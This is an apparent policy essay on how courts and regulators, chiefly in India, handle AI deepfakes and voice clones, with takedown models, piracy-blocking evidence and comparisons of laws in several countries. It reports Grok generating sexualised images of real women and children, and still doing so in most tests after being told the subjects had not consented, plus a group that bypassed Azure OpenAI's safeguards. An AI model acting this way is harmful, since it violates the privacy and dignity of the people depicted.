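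Now suppose that the fan also published the model's weights. Many singer models use retrieval-based voice conversion, the method that the Arijit Singh order calls "Real Voice Cloning". Its software is free, its general part contains nothing of the singer, and her voice is in a separate file small enough to send to a friend. Anyone with the file can produce songs on a home computer. Each measure then works quite differently:

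| Measure | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse her name | Blocks obvious requests | The user can rename the file |
| Match her voice | The operator checks each upload | Nobody checks |
| Ask for consent | Possible before cloning | The user skips it |
| Remove her from the weights | The operator replaces the model | Old copies keep working |
| Mark the output | Every song can carry a mark | The user can switch it off |
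| Keep records | The operator can identify the account | There is no account |

An order against the developers of the free software would not help the singer, because they have nothing of hers to delete. They could release a new version that blocks her voice, but users could keep the old one. She could still sue the fan, if she can find him, and whoever posts the songs.

She could also sue the site that people download the file from. Arijit Singh may already have done this. Inc42's *Bombay HC Restrains AI Platforms From Unauthorised Cloning Of Arijit Singh's Voice* lists Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, among the parties he sued, and the order lists huggingface.co among the domain names whose registrants had to be disclosed. Hugging Face is therefore probably the unnamed platform with the 456 songs. If so, Chagla restrained a library of other people's models in the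 same terms as the companies that sold cloned songs.

Ordering a library to delete a model file that it knows about is worthwhile, because most casual users will not look for the model on obscure forums once the main library removes it. Removal does little against a determined user, who can train a replacement from about ten minutes of clean recordings, and a famous singer's recordings are on every streaming service. Against such users, the remedy depends on the platforms where people post the songs, and on matching copies of recordings that a judge has already examined.

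### Two American suits

American plaintiffs have also sued operators they could not at first identify, and the results are better documented. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. One operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 in penalties and to stop running such sites.

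Because Chiu sued over the tools, he did not have to trace individual pictures. His task was easier than Arijit Singh's because these sites existed to digitally undress people, which makes them the nearest AI equivalent of the "rogue website" in the Delhi piracy cases. As a public official, he could also act for every victim, including those who could not afford a lawyer. An Indian court could treat such a site much as it treats a pirate site, without deciding what general-purpose tools must do.

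In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people over alleged misuse of its own AI service, Azure OpenAI. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to get in, bypassed its safeguards and sold access to others. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said the network had produced sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

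Microsoft had its own logs and investigators, and a commercial reason to use them. It named these people within about two months. An Indian actor has none of these advantages, but a court can partly make up for that by ordering a developer to keep the relevant records and disclose the account behind a particular fake. Such an order would probably help more than another general ban on misuse "through AI", but only if the user went through a company's service, since someone running a downloaded model at home leaves no such records.

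## Measuring whether the orders keep up

Indian judges have now issued orders to uploaders, platforms, registrars and toolmakers, but hardly anyone has checked what happened afterwards. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. An order might reduce the number of fakes online on a given day, or the number of times people watch them. These can differ a lot, because removing a clip that nobody watches has little effect on views, and removing one after two million views comes too late to prevent them. An order might also reduce the number of victims, either people imitated or viewers who lose money to a scam, or persuade the maker to stop.

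Lawyers and reporters mostly count links, since links are what the orders list. This is a poor measure, partly because a plaintiff's team can raise the number by listing more of them. In one 2026 suit, probably Vivek Oberoi's because the order has the same date, 5 February, the Delhi High Court took some links out of an interim order because they had "no relevance to the plaintiff's personality rights". Lawyers for several defendants told the judge that the plaintiff had added unconnected links to stop information about wrongdoing from spreading. A simple count would include all of those links as successes, along with all 6,884 on Janhvi Kapoor's list, though the judge initially ordered only 552 of hers removed.

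### The one table of orders

The only systematic list of these orders is in Ritwik Sharma's article for the NALSAR Tech Law Forum. He searched SCC Online for High Court and Supreme Court judgments containing words such as "deepfake" or "AI tools". He kept only cases in which someone had asked for a deepfake of themselves to be taken down, which left 25 successful orders up to 9 February 2026. For each, he noted the court, the year, the plaintiff's sex, the apparent purpose of the fake and the right the judge relied on.

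| Among the 25 orders | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the Delhi High Court | 19 | 76% |
| Fake had a commercial purpose, alone or with others | 21 | 84% |
| Fake was sexual, alone or with other purposes | 9 | 36% |
| Plaintiff classed as a woman | 4 | 16% |
| Plaintiff not a celebrity, in Sharma's view | 2 | 8% |

The Delhi figure reflects one correction to Sharma's table, which places Akira Nandan's suit in Bombay although a Delhi judge heard it. His article also misprints the last share as 0.08% and marks Ankur Warikoo's order as not involving AI, although Warikoo sued over deepfakes. He classes the two corporate plaintiffs by gender, the National Stock Exchange as male and the broadcaster T.V. Today Network as female, presumably according to whose face the fakes used. So only three women in the table sued in their own names.

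Sharma contrasts the small share of women among people who won orders with a 2023 study that found that nearly all deepfake victims are female and nearly all deepfakes are sexual. However, he is comparing people who won in court with fakes circulating online, and the 2023 count might not have included scam adverts. His search also missed at least seven orders against AI imitations, including Asha Bhosle's. Adding those would raise the share of women only from 16% to 19%, so his finding that women won few of the orders still holds.

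The method has bigger gaps than these. Sharma included only successful orders, so readers can't tell from his list how often judges refuse. He did not search the district courts, where people without much money would be more likely to sue. He also did not follow any case past the order, so his table does not record whether any fakes came down.

Sharma counts one order in 2023, four in 2024 and 19 in 2025, and expects at least as many in 2026. He is probably right, but the growth doesn't show whether the courts are keeping up. That would require knowing how many unlawful fakes of people in India appeared in the same years, and nobody has published even a rough estimate. He also notes that no deepfake takedown case had reached the Supreme Court, and takes this as a sign that the orders rest on clear violations of law. A simpler explanation is that most of the people under these orders are anonymous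 or never appeared in court, and such people don't appeal. Kumar describes the whole body of law as unopposed rather than settled.

### Who is missing from the courtroom

At a September 2025 hearing in Karan Johar's suit, Meta's lawyer warned that a blanket injunction would open the floodgates to litigation, Srivastava reported. He was largely right about the numbers, since by 2026 a star was filing a new complaint in Delhi almost every week. But nearly all the plaintiffs were already famous. Those after Sharma's cut-off include film actors, cricketers and politicians, and Arjun Kapoor won a decree in October 2026, Thapliyal reported.

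Delhi attracts these suits for the procedural reasons Kumar sets out and because, she adds, plaintiffs get a hearing within the same week. Money also matters. The Delhi High Court hears ordinary civil suits worth more than 20 million rupees, and the court fee is roughly 1% of the amount claimed. A suit valued just over that threshold therefore costs about 200,000 rupees to file, close to India's annual income per head. Lawyers' fees are extra. Nobody publishes a typical figure, but the senior advocates who appear for film stars can charge more than the court fee for a single appearance. The plaintiff must then pay people to search for new links, perhaps for years.

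Someone who wants three links removed can claim less and sue in a district court for a far smaller fee. Indian law also entitles every woman to free legal aid, whatever her income. So cost is not an absolute bar, but a woman who finds a sexual fake of herself would have to know about legal aid, obtain it, and find a lawyer who has handled such a case while the clip spreads.

Sharma blames the legal grounds more than the cost. Judges mostly relied on personality and publicity rights, which he thinks favour people whose faces have commercial value. He points to a Punjab and Haryana decision that could be used to exclude non-celebrities. He thinks judges should rely on privacy, defamation or "digital personhood", a phrase the Bombay High Court used when it protected the actor Shilpa Shetty Kundra against AI-made content.

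This is good advice, but I doubt the legal ground is the main obstacle. In one of the two non-celebrity cases, *Kamya Buch v. JIX5A*, the Delhi High Court granted an order because it found the sexual fakes "deplorable" and "defamatory", and the judge didn't ask whether Buch was well known. In the other, Akshay Tanna won because a fake impersonating him was misleading and damaged his reputation. Sharma lists only successes, so his list can't show that ordinary people sue and lose. It is at least as likely that they seldom sue.

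Fear of exposure probably keeps many victims from coming forward. In July 2025 the Madras High Court heard the case of a lawyer whose former partner had allegedly recorded intimate videos of her without consent. The videos were real, but victims of AI-made ones face the same obstacles. Bar and Bench's *Madras High Court directs MeitY to frame protocol for victims* reports that the police had put her name in their case file and that male officers had watched the video in her presence. Justice N. Anand Venkatesh said that many women would suffer silently rather than complain, and asked the IT ministry for a way to get images removed without exposing the victim. The ministry has since published a removal procedure (MeitY) that does not require a lawsuit.

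Even a victim who knows who made the fake can spend years in court. *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* (2026), by the lawyer David Louk, describes a New Jersey teenager who learned in October 2023 that a classmate had used the site Clothoff to turn her Instagram photographs into nudes. Prosecutors brought no charges, partly because the witnesses would not cooperate. She sued the classmate in February 2024 and the site's alleged operator, a company in the British Virgin Islands, in October 2025. Louk concludes that governments should bring more of these cases alongside the victims. Such cases would also protect people left out of an Indian order, which is made for a single plaintiff.

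### What happens to the links

No court, ministry or researcher has published an audit of how many listed links came down, how quickly, or how many reappeared. The available evidence is a handful of reports from single cases.

The most useful example concerns Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan. In early September 2025, a Delhi judge ordered 518 listed links and posts removed. About a month later, Reuters found YouTube videos similar to those in Abhishek's court papers. In one, he poses and suddenly kisses an actress. In another, a crocodile chases him while the actor Salman Khan tries to save him. One channel, AI Bollywood Ishq, had 259 AI-made "love stories" with 16.5 million total views, a quarter of them from one video of Khan and Aishwarya in a pool.

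The channel's owner had also posted a tutorial in which he typed a prompt into Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to get a still image, then animated it with Hailuo, a Chinese video generator. Reuters took no more than five minutes to make a clip of two Bollywood lookalikes in a fistfight, and video generators have improved since then.

The channel was gone within days of the story. Reuters (2025) reported YouTube's statement that the creator had deleted it, and found some similar videos still up that Friday. This doesn't prove that anyone disobeyed the judge, because the removal order covered listed links and the surviving videos were apparently different uploads. But the news story got rid of 259 videos that the lawsuit had left up, probably by frightening the one person making them.

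Some defendants remove material before the court makes any order. According to Indian Kanoon's copy of the record of 13 October 2025, one defendant in Kumar Sanu's suit took down its links after receiving the papers. A count of orders misses these removals, while a count of all removals wrongly includes them as results of a court order.

The Madras case is the best evidence on reposting. The woman's images had spread to more than 70 websites, and the judge gave the ministry 48 hours to have them removed. The ministry instructed the platforms, and the telecoms department told internet providers to block the sites. At the next hearing her lawyer said the images had resurfaced on 39 websites. If these were all new copies, the images had returned to more than half as many sites within days. Her lawyer had asked for software that recognises known images.

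It would not take much money to measure whether the orders keep up. The list attached to Khushi Kapoor's order has 170 links, and Alakh Pandey's has 56. A student could open each link a day, a week and six months after the order and record which still work. Estimating how many fakes nobody has listed is harder, but a method ecologists use to count fish would work. Two people search separately for fakes of the same actor on the same day. If the first finds 100, the second finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the first has found half of what the second found, and so probably about half of all the fakes. That suggests about 200 in total. The true number would be higher, because both searchers are likely to find the same easy ones.

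An audit like this needs public lists, but publishing a link to a sexual fake advertises it. That danger lasts only as long as the link works, and nobody has measured how many people follow links from court orders. A judge could publish the order at once and attach the list after the removal deadline, leaving out any links to sexual fakes that still work. A court officer could check those.

### Why finding the links matters most

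A small model helps to show which part of the process limits the result. The numbers are invented, but the rule behind them holds for any steady flow:

live links = new links per day × average days each stays online

Suppose people post 20 new unlawful links about an actor every day. Her team searches once a week and finds 80% of them. A link is up for an average of 3.5 days before the next search, and the platform then takes 36 hours to remove it, so the ones they find stay up for five days on average. The links her team misses stay up for 180 days, until the uploader deletes them or the site closes.

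- Found links: 16 a day × 5 days = 80
- Missed links: 4 a day × 180 days = 720

About 800 links are live at any time, and nine in ten of them are unreported. If a judge cuts the removal time from 36 hours to three, the number of reported links still live falls from 80 to 58, and the total falls to 778. If the platform still takes 36 hours but the actor's team finds 95% of new links, the total falls to 275. Finding one more of every hundred new links would reduce the total by 35, compared with 22 for the faster deadline.

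The result depends on how long missed links stay up. If they stayed up for 30 days instead of 180, the total would be 200. The stricter deadline would cut it to 178 and better searching to 125, so better searching would still help more, though by a smaller margin.

Most of the orders leave plaintiffs to search for impersonations themselves. According to ThePrint, Google's lawyer said at a hearing in Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's suit that the company could act only on specific links that someone had flagged. A celebrity can hire a firm to search, while a schoolteacher has to do it herself, so richer plaintiffs would still have an advantage even if filing were free.

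A count of live links gives a clip the same weight on its first day as on its hundredth, though a clip can gain many of its views within hours. Louk cites sexual AI images of Taylor Swift that gained over 45 million views in 17 hours before they were removed, less than half the time that a 36-hour deadline allows. To see how early views affect the measurement, suppose that every clip gets half of its lifetime views in its first 12 hours, half of the remainder in the next 12, and so on.

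| Search | Links found | Removal after report | Live links | Views that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 80% | 36 hours | 800 | 99% |
| Weekly | 80% | 3 hours | 778 | 93% |
| Weekly | 95% | 36 hours | 275 | 99% |
| Daily | 80% | 36 hours | 752 | 95% |
| Daily | 80% | 3 hours | 730 | 64% |
| Daily | 95% | 3 hours | 192 | 57% |

With weekly searches, the order prevents almost no views, however many links the team finds, because most of the viewing is already over. The three-hour deadline becomes valuable when combined with daily searches. Together they prevent more than a third of the views, although the number of live links hardly changes. An order could therefore look useless when measured by live links but quite good when measured by views prevented.

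Some fakes spread more slowly, such as the Warikoo scam video, which gathered its views over months. For these, the count of live links is the better guide. Searchers also tend to find popular clips first, so a team that finds 80% of the links may be finding clips with more than 80% of the views. Platforms have the daily view counts needed to tell whether fast or slow spread is more common.

### What blocking pirate sites did

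The Delhi judges borrowed their method from piracy cases, and researchers have measured its results there. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. Internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site with a reported 3.7 million users, in 2012. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. None of these blocks took the pirated films offline.

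The researchers had records of the sites a large panel of British internet users visited. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each round of blocking. If blocking worked, the heavy users should have changed their habits more.

Blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase the use of legal services. Its users went to other pirate sites or used software to bypass the block. After the 2013 and 2014 rounds of blocking, affected users pirated less overall and used paid legal streaming sites 7% to 12% more. Danaher and colleagues found evidence that this happened because of the trouble of finding another pirate site. Users probably know another site when one is blocked, but when 53 are blocked they have to look for a new one, learn how it works and risk a virus, so a subscription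 starts to seem easier.

The researchers followed people for only three months after each round, so they could not tell how long the change lasted, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2020). TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that later work found similar effects from blocking in India and Brazil between 2019 and 2021, though blocking 174 sites in Brazil also sent some users to pirate sites that were still open. *From Bootleg to Binge*, by some of the same researchers, found that after police shut down Brazil's largest pirate streaming site in 2015, its users spent 61% more time on other pirate streaming sites, and their visits to Netflix rose by only 6%.

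How far this carries over to imitations depends on how people come across them. Some people look for sexual fakes by typing an actress's name into a search engine, much as they would look for a pirated film. Removing the results and blocking many sites at once should discourage casual searchers, but blocking one site should do little. Scam adverts and political fakes turn up in a feed or a family WhatsApp group without a search, so making them harder to search for has no effect.

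The other difference is the source. Danaher and colleagues note that closing Megaupload, which stored about 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, did raise film sales, because pirates would have had to upload all of it again. When German authorities closed Kino.to, which only held links to files stored elsewhere, new link sites replaced it. Taking down a deepfake is more like closing Kino.to, even though the platform deletes the actual file, because the maker can produce another fake in five minutes. The counterpart of Megaupload's store of files is the model or tool that makes the fakes.

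That makes the British result more relevant to orders against toolmakers than to lists of links. An order against one voice-cloning site probably resembles the blocking of The Pirate Bay, because customers can quickly switch to a competitor. An order against dozens of them might discourage casual users, who would then have to learn to run a model at home.

Indian judges had not tried this by early 2026. An earlier version of Sharma's article, in the Law School Policy Review (2026), says that sites for making fake nudes had entirely escaped the country's courts. A suit would need to name dozens of them. Louk cites a 2025 analysis of 85 such sites with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month, and warns that free models make them easy to rebuild. The San Francisco suit against 16 sites comes closest to a test, but nobody seems to have measured whether visitors to the ten that closed or left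 California gave up or went to other sites.

### If a few people make most of the fakes

The model assumes that new links keep arriving at the same rate whatever the court does. Plaintiffs can fairly object that an order may also stop the person making the links. Suppose a single scam network posts half of the actor's 20 daily links. If the order leads to the network being identified and it stops posting, ten links a day remain, and the number of live links falls from 800 to 400 once the old ones are gone. That reduction is about 18 times the one from the three-hour deadline. If instead 200 unconnected people each post one link every ten days, identifying ten of them would reduce the total by only 40.

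It matters a great deal whether a few people make most of the impersonations, but there is little evidence on this. One channel, AI Bollywood Ishq, had half as many videos as the whole Bachchan order had links, and a handful of defendants were behind the clear scams in Sadhguru's case. On the other hand, the tools are cheap and anyone can follow a tutorial. I'd guess that investment scams are fairly concentrated, since they need payment accounts and people to run the WhatsApp groups, and that jokes and sexual fakes are much less so.

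The orders give plaintiffs a way to find out who is behind the accounts. Live Law's *Delhi High Court To Pass Interim Order On Filmmaker Karan Johar's Plea* reports that at the hearing on 17 September 2025 Justice Arora said Google, Meta and X would provide login records and basic subscriber details. Two accounts that share a login address probably belong to the same person, so a plaintiff with records from all three platforms could begin to map a network. Nobody has published how often such records led to a real person, how many of those people stopped, or how many were punished for contempt.

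An order also makes platforms respond faster, and the model underestimates this effect if it starts from 36 hours. Meta left one copy of the Warikoo scam up for months after he complained. If a platform took 60 days to act on a report without an order, the actor would have about 1,740 live links, compared with 800 under a 36-hour order. Shortening the deadline from 36 hours to three would barely change the number. The first order helps a plaintiff much more than any later tightening of its deadline.

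The platforms and the plaintiff's lawyers already have most of the missing figures. The platforms know when each listed clip went up, when it came down and how many people saw it in between, and the lawyers know which accounts they identified. A judge could ask both sides to bring those numbers to the next hearing, which in these suits is often months away.

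## Duties that apply without a court order

An injunction protects the person who sued, usually after the fake has spread, while a general rule binds every service in advance and also protects people who never sue. On 10 February 2026, India's government issued such rules for AI-made media as amendments to the IT Rules, which platforms must follow to keep their safe harbour. The amendments took effect ten days later, and every Delhi court order since then has operated alongside them.

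### What India's rules require

The amendments apply to "synthetically generated information", which means sound, pictures or video that someone has made or altered by computer so that it seems real, and that shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as real. The definition, which Nanda (2026) reprints in *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, excludes good-faith editing, routine documents and ordinary enhancement.

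The investment advert with a cloned voice clearly meets the definition, while the reel showing the preacher as a snake probably doesn't. The definition doesn't cover false quotes in plain text, like some of those Kangana Ranaut sued over, or a chatbot's typed replies, however closely they imitate an actress.

A service that lets users create such media must use technical measures to stop them from making four kinds:

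- child abuse material, intimate images without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content
- false documents and electronic records
- material that helps people make or obtain explosives or weapons
- false depictions of a person's identity, voice, conduct or words, or of an event, that are likely to deceive

The fourth kind resembles the impersonation category that Justice Bhambhani accepted in Alakh Pandey's case. But a judge applies the test to a finished clip with its caption and account name, while a tool has to apply it before the clip exists, without knowing where the user will post it or whether the caption will say "parody". Nanda objects that realism is a poor guide to deception, since much art and satire is realistic.

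Everything else that users make with the tool must carry a clear label. The service must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that traces the media to the tool, and must not let anyone remove the label or the metadata, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI generated content* (2026). The ministry dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label cover a tenth of the picture.

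Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with software before publishing, and label synthetic posts.

The main weakness of these rules is the penalty. A company that breaks them loses its safe harbour, but makers of AI tools such as Jammable may not have one. The penalty is therefore most effective against Meta and Google, which depend on safe harbour, and least effective against a cloning site abroad. It does not apply to people who run a model at home.

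### Two hours, three hours

The amendments also cut the time platforms have to remove content. *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a page on the government information portal Vikaspedia, sets out the new limits.

| What the platform receives | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
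| A complaint about nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The second row matters most to victims because the person in the fake can complain directly, without a lawyer or proof of fame, and the platform has to act faster than any Delhi judge has required.

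Judges have since set longer deadlines than the three-hour limit in the first row. In August 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh gave the government and a stock-photo company 36 hours, and in October Justice Mahajan gave shopping sites 72. A shopping site that took 30 hours would have obeyed Justice Mahajan's order but missed the three-hour limit. A court would probably apply the judge's own deadline, but I know of no ruling on the point, and a cautious platform will meet the shorter one.

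Users who break the rules can lose their accounts, and the service may disclose their identity to the victim. Nanda worries most that no judge or official supervises this disclosure, so someone could use a false complaint to unmask a critic. The worry is reasonable but perhaps overstated, because the clause allows disclosure only "in accordance with applicable law", and Vikaspedia's summary also mentions due process. A platform could reasonably refuse to name anyone without a court order. But since the deadline for handling a complaint is two hours and the rules don't say who decides, some platforms may name users without one.

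Rule 2(1B) lets platforms keep their safe harbour when they take down synthetic media under the rules, which protects those that remove too much. Nanda doubts that this clause is valid, because a ministry's rule cannot override the Act's condition that a platform must not select or modify what users send. If a court agreed, platforms would endanger their safe harbour by removing media as the rules require.

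### Five million removals

Most of the trouble has come from a different clause, Rule 4(4). It used to require only that the biggest platforms "endeavour" to find exact copies of material they had already removed under a court order or official notice. Since February they have had to find these copies, using automated tools. The rule also calls for human oversight and regular checks for accuracy and bias (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi's automated takedown law*).

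Meta restricted 41,357 items in India in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. If nearly all of the increase came after 20 February, Meta was then restricting about as many items each day as it had in the entire second half of 2025. Meta attributes the increase to software that finds "100% identical copies", not to the number of legal requests.

Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, cites government figures showing that platforms received requests covering roughly 298,000 links between March and July, 82% of them sent by state authorities.

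On 25 November the social media head of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the copying rule. The petition lists posts that Meta blocked in India, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute to the late father of Rahul Gandhi, the party's leader in parliament. According to the petition, the posts had only Gandhi's name or photograph in common, and none of Meta's notices cited a court order or government direction. Meta opposed the petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

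The legal news site LiveLaw has also sued, over two Instagram reels about Supreme Court hearings. LiveLaw (2026) reported that the Delhi High Court issued notice on 19 November. Sinha adds that Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October.

These cases bear on the filter for known files, which seemed accurate when it contained only files a judge had examined. A birthday greeting could have been blocked in at least three ways. Meta's software might match more loosely than Meta says. An official might have listed a harmless post. Or a listed post might have combined an unlawful caption with an ordinary photograph of Gandhi, and the software then removed the photograph wherever it appeared. In the last two scenarios, the software would match files perfectly but still block harmless posts, because the error was in the list. Meta has not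 published enough to show which happened.

The same rule requires a large platform that removes a clip under a John Doe order to look for exact copies on its own, even if the judge refused a dynamic injunction. This helps a woman who keeps finding the same sexual fake, but it also makes errors in a plaintiff's list more harmful. If a list of obscene links includes a Women's Day GIF by mistake, as may have happened in Pandey's case, the platform could remove every identical copy.

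People whose posts are removed have had little success finding out why. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes officials making platforms remove posts with little transparency or legal recourse. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, found that a freedom-of-information request about notices sent through the Sahyog portal went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

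The threat of losing safe harbour can also be used for purposes other than protecting victims. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose the protection unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised for the brief removal of a reel by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Losing safe harbour is a penalty for leaving up unlawful posts, but the committee threatened it over the removal of a lawful one.

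### Other countries' rules

The American **TAKE IT DOWN Act**, signed in May 2025, is much narrower. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones that look real. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A victim whose request the platform ignores can complain online, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains, but cannot sue the platform under that part of the Act.

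The FTC began enforcement by sending letters. Its chairman wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Meta, Reddit and X, about a week before the deadline (FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) lists them). The agency then warned 12 "nudify" sites, of the kind San Francisco sued, that each violation could cost them up to $53,088 (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026)). A duty to remove published images fits such sites badly, because many of them return the picture only to the person who asked for it.

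The **NO FAKES Act** is closer to the Indian personality rights cases, but it is still a bill. Senators and representatives reintroduced it in April 2025. It would give everyone in the United States an enforceable right over realistic digital copies of their voice and face. Platforms would have to remove reported copies and use digital fingerprints to stop the same file from being reposted. Toolmakers would be liable only if their product is primarily designed to make unauthorised copies of particular people. This test would cover a page selling Arijit Singh's voice but not a general voice-cloning tool. *Grokster* drew roughly the same line, which Justice Chagla's order blurred. The bill has exemptions for news, documentary, satire and parody.

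**Article 50** of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect, and requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on these duties on 20 July. The duties began to apply on 2 August, though under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Evidently satirical or artistic works need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Article 50 gives no rights to the person depicted. A clearly labelled fake sex video complies with it, so the victim has to rely on other laws.

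**Denmark's** government proposed in 2025 to amend the copyright act to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's face, voice or body without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. It would not depend on fame, goodwill or commercial use, so a schoolteacher would have a direct claim, whereas in India she would have to build one from privacy cases. The government wanted the change in force by 31 March 2026, but it is safest to treat it as a proposal.

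**China** has gone furthest on labels. Its labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate content must attach both a visible label and hidden metadata. The height of the label text on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, according to the compliance firm Tech Jack Solutions. When a user uploads a file, platforms must read its metadata and add a notice that the content is or may be AI-made. Separate rules, in force since January 2023, require services that edit faces or voices to tell users to get the consent of the person they are imitating.

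| Law and status | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | How fast | Who enforces | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2026 IT Rules; in force | Platforms, and services that let users create AI media | Creation or upload; a complaint, court order or official notice | Prevention and labels from the start; removal in 2 hours to 7 days | Courts, by denying the safe harbour; officials, by notice | Routine editing and documents; no express exemption for parody |
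| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act; in force | Platforms for users' posts; people who publish the images | A valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours | FTC; prosecutors against individuals | Email and internet access services |
| US, NO FAKES Act; a bill | Makers and distributors of copies; platforms; tools designed for copying particular people | Unauthorised copying; a notice to the platform | As soon as feasible | The person copied, in court | News, documentary, satire, parody |
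| EU, Article 50; in force | Developers; professional users | Generating or publishing the content | At first exposure at the latest | National authorities, with fines | Routine editing help; lighter duty for art and satire |
| Denmark; proposed | Anyone who shares the imitation | Sharing without consent | No fixed time | The person imitated, in court | Parody, satire, caricature |
| China, labelling measures; in force | Developers, platforms, users | Generating or uploading | At once | The internet regulator and three other government bodies | Visible label at a user's request, if the service keeps a log |

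Only the Indian, American and Danish rules give the imitated person a way to get a fake removed. The Indian and Chinese rules are the only ones that require both developers and platforms to act before anyone complains.

### Grok, January 2026

In late December 2025, X users discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and people she knew could see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. Musk at first joined in, asking for a bikini version of himself, and later said that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences", according to the technology blog Techdirt.

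The Indian IT ministry was among the first regulators to act. On 2 January 2026 it demanded that X remove the images, act against the users, review Grok's design and safeguards, and report within 72 hours on what it had done. It also warned that X could lose its safe harbour. The ministry relied on the older rules because the February amendments did not exist yet. X later told the government that it had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

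Around 9 January X limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, which many critics saw as charging for the abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. On 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general opened a separate investigation on 14 January. The same day X announced that Grok on its platform would no longer edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothes, for any user. The European Commission began formal proceedings on 26 January.

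So X changed the tool twelve days after the Indian notice and about three weeks after the craze began. By comparison, Justice Mahajan of the Delhi High Court granted his order in the sexual deepfake case on 13 January, one day before X's announcement but about three months after one of the plaintiffs had found the videos. His order covered particular videos, whereas X's change, despite its faults, applied to every woman with a photograph on the site.

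Several governments, the press and nervous advertisers all put pressure on X in the same fortnight, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects, so no single regulator should get the credit. X was also unusually easy to pressure, because the same group owned the tool and the platform, and X would lose millions of users if a country blocked it. A nudify site with no office and no reputation to protect has much less to fear from a ministry's letter.

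The fix, which regulators were quick to demand but slower to check, was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown had not consented, it still produced sexualised images in 45 of their first 55 attempts.

Private lawsuits have moved more slowly. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in mid-January over images of her. Techdirt reported on 21 July that a number of people were still suing xAI, and that xAI had now sued one of its own users over illegal images.

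Most of the laws in the table would have been of limited help against the Grok pictures. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures would fall outside it. Labels would not have helped, since viewers already knew that Grok had made the pictures. The Danish right would have covered the pictures, but each woman would have had to report them herself. India's prevention duty fits the case best, because it applies to the tool and its first category includes material that invades bodily privacy.

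Several lawmakers concluded that they should ban the tools. The EU deal in May included a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent. Minnesota also banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks Grok's conduct deserves contempt but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and plainly unconstitutional. Such bans are hard to draft because an image editor that can change a coat into a dress can also remove the coat, so a ban has to depend on what the company allows or advertises.

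### When to sue and when to legislate

An Indian victim of a sexual fake should normally start by complaining to the platform. This is free, the platform has two hours to act, and she doesn't have to put her name in a court file. A court order is better when the platform does nothing, when she needs a judge to make it reveal who uploaded the fake, or when one identifiable person keeps making new ones. Disputed political clips should also go to a judge, because no reviewer can settle them in two hours.

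Statutes work better than injunctions where misuse is easy to recognise and has many victims. No court could have heard a suit from every woman whose clothes Grok removed in pictures, and few of the women would have sued. Only a general duty, or a regulator with power over the tool, can prevent such pictures from being made.

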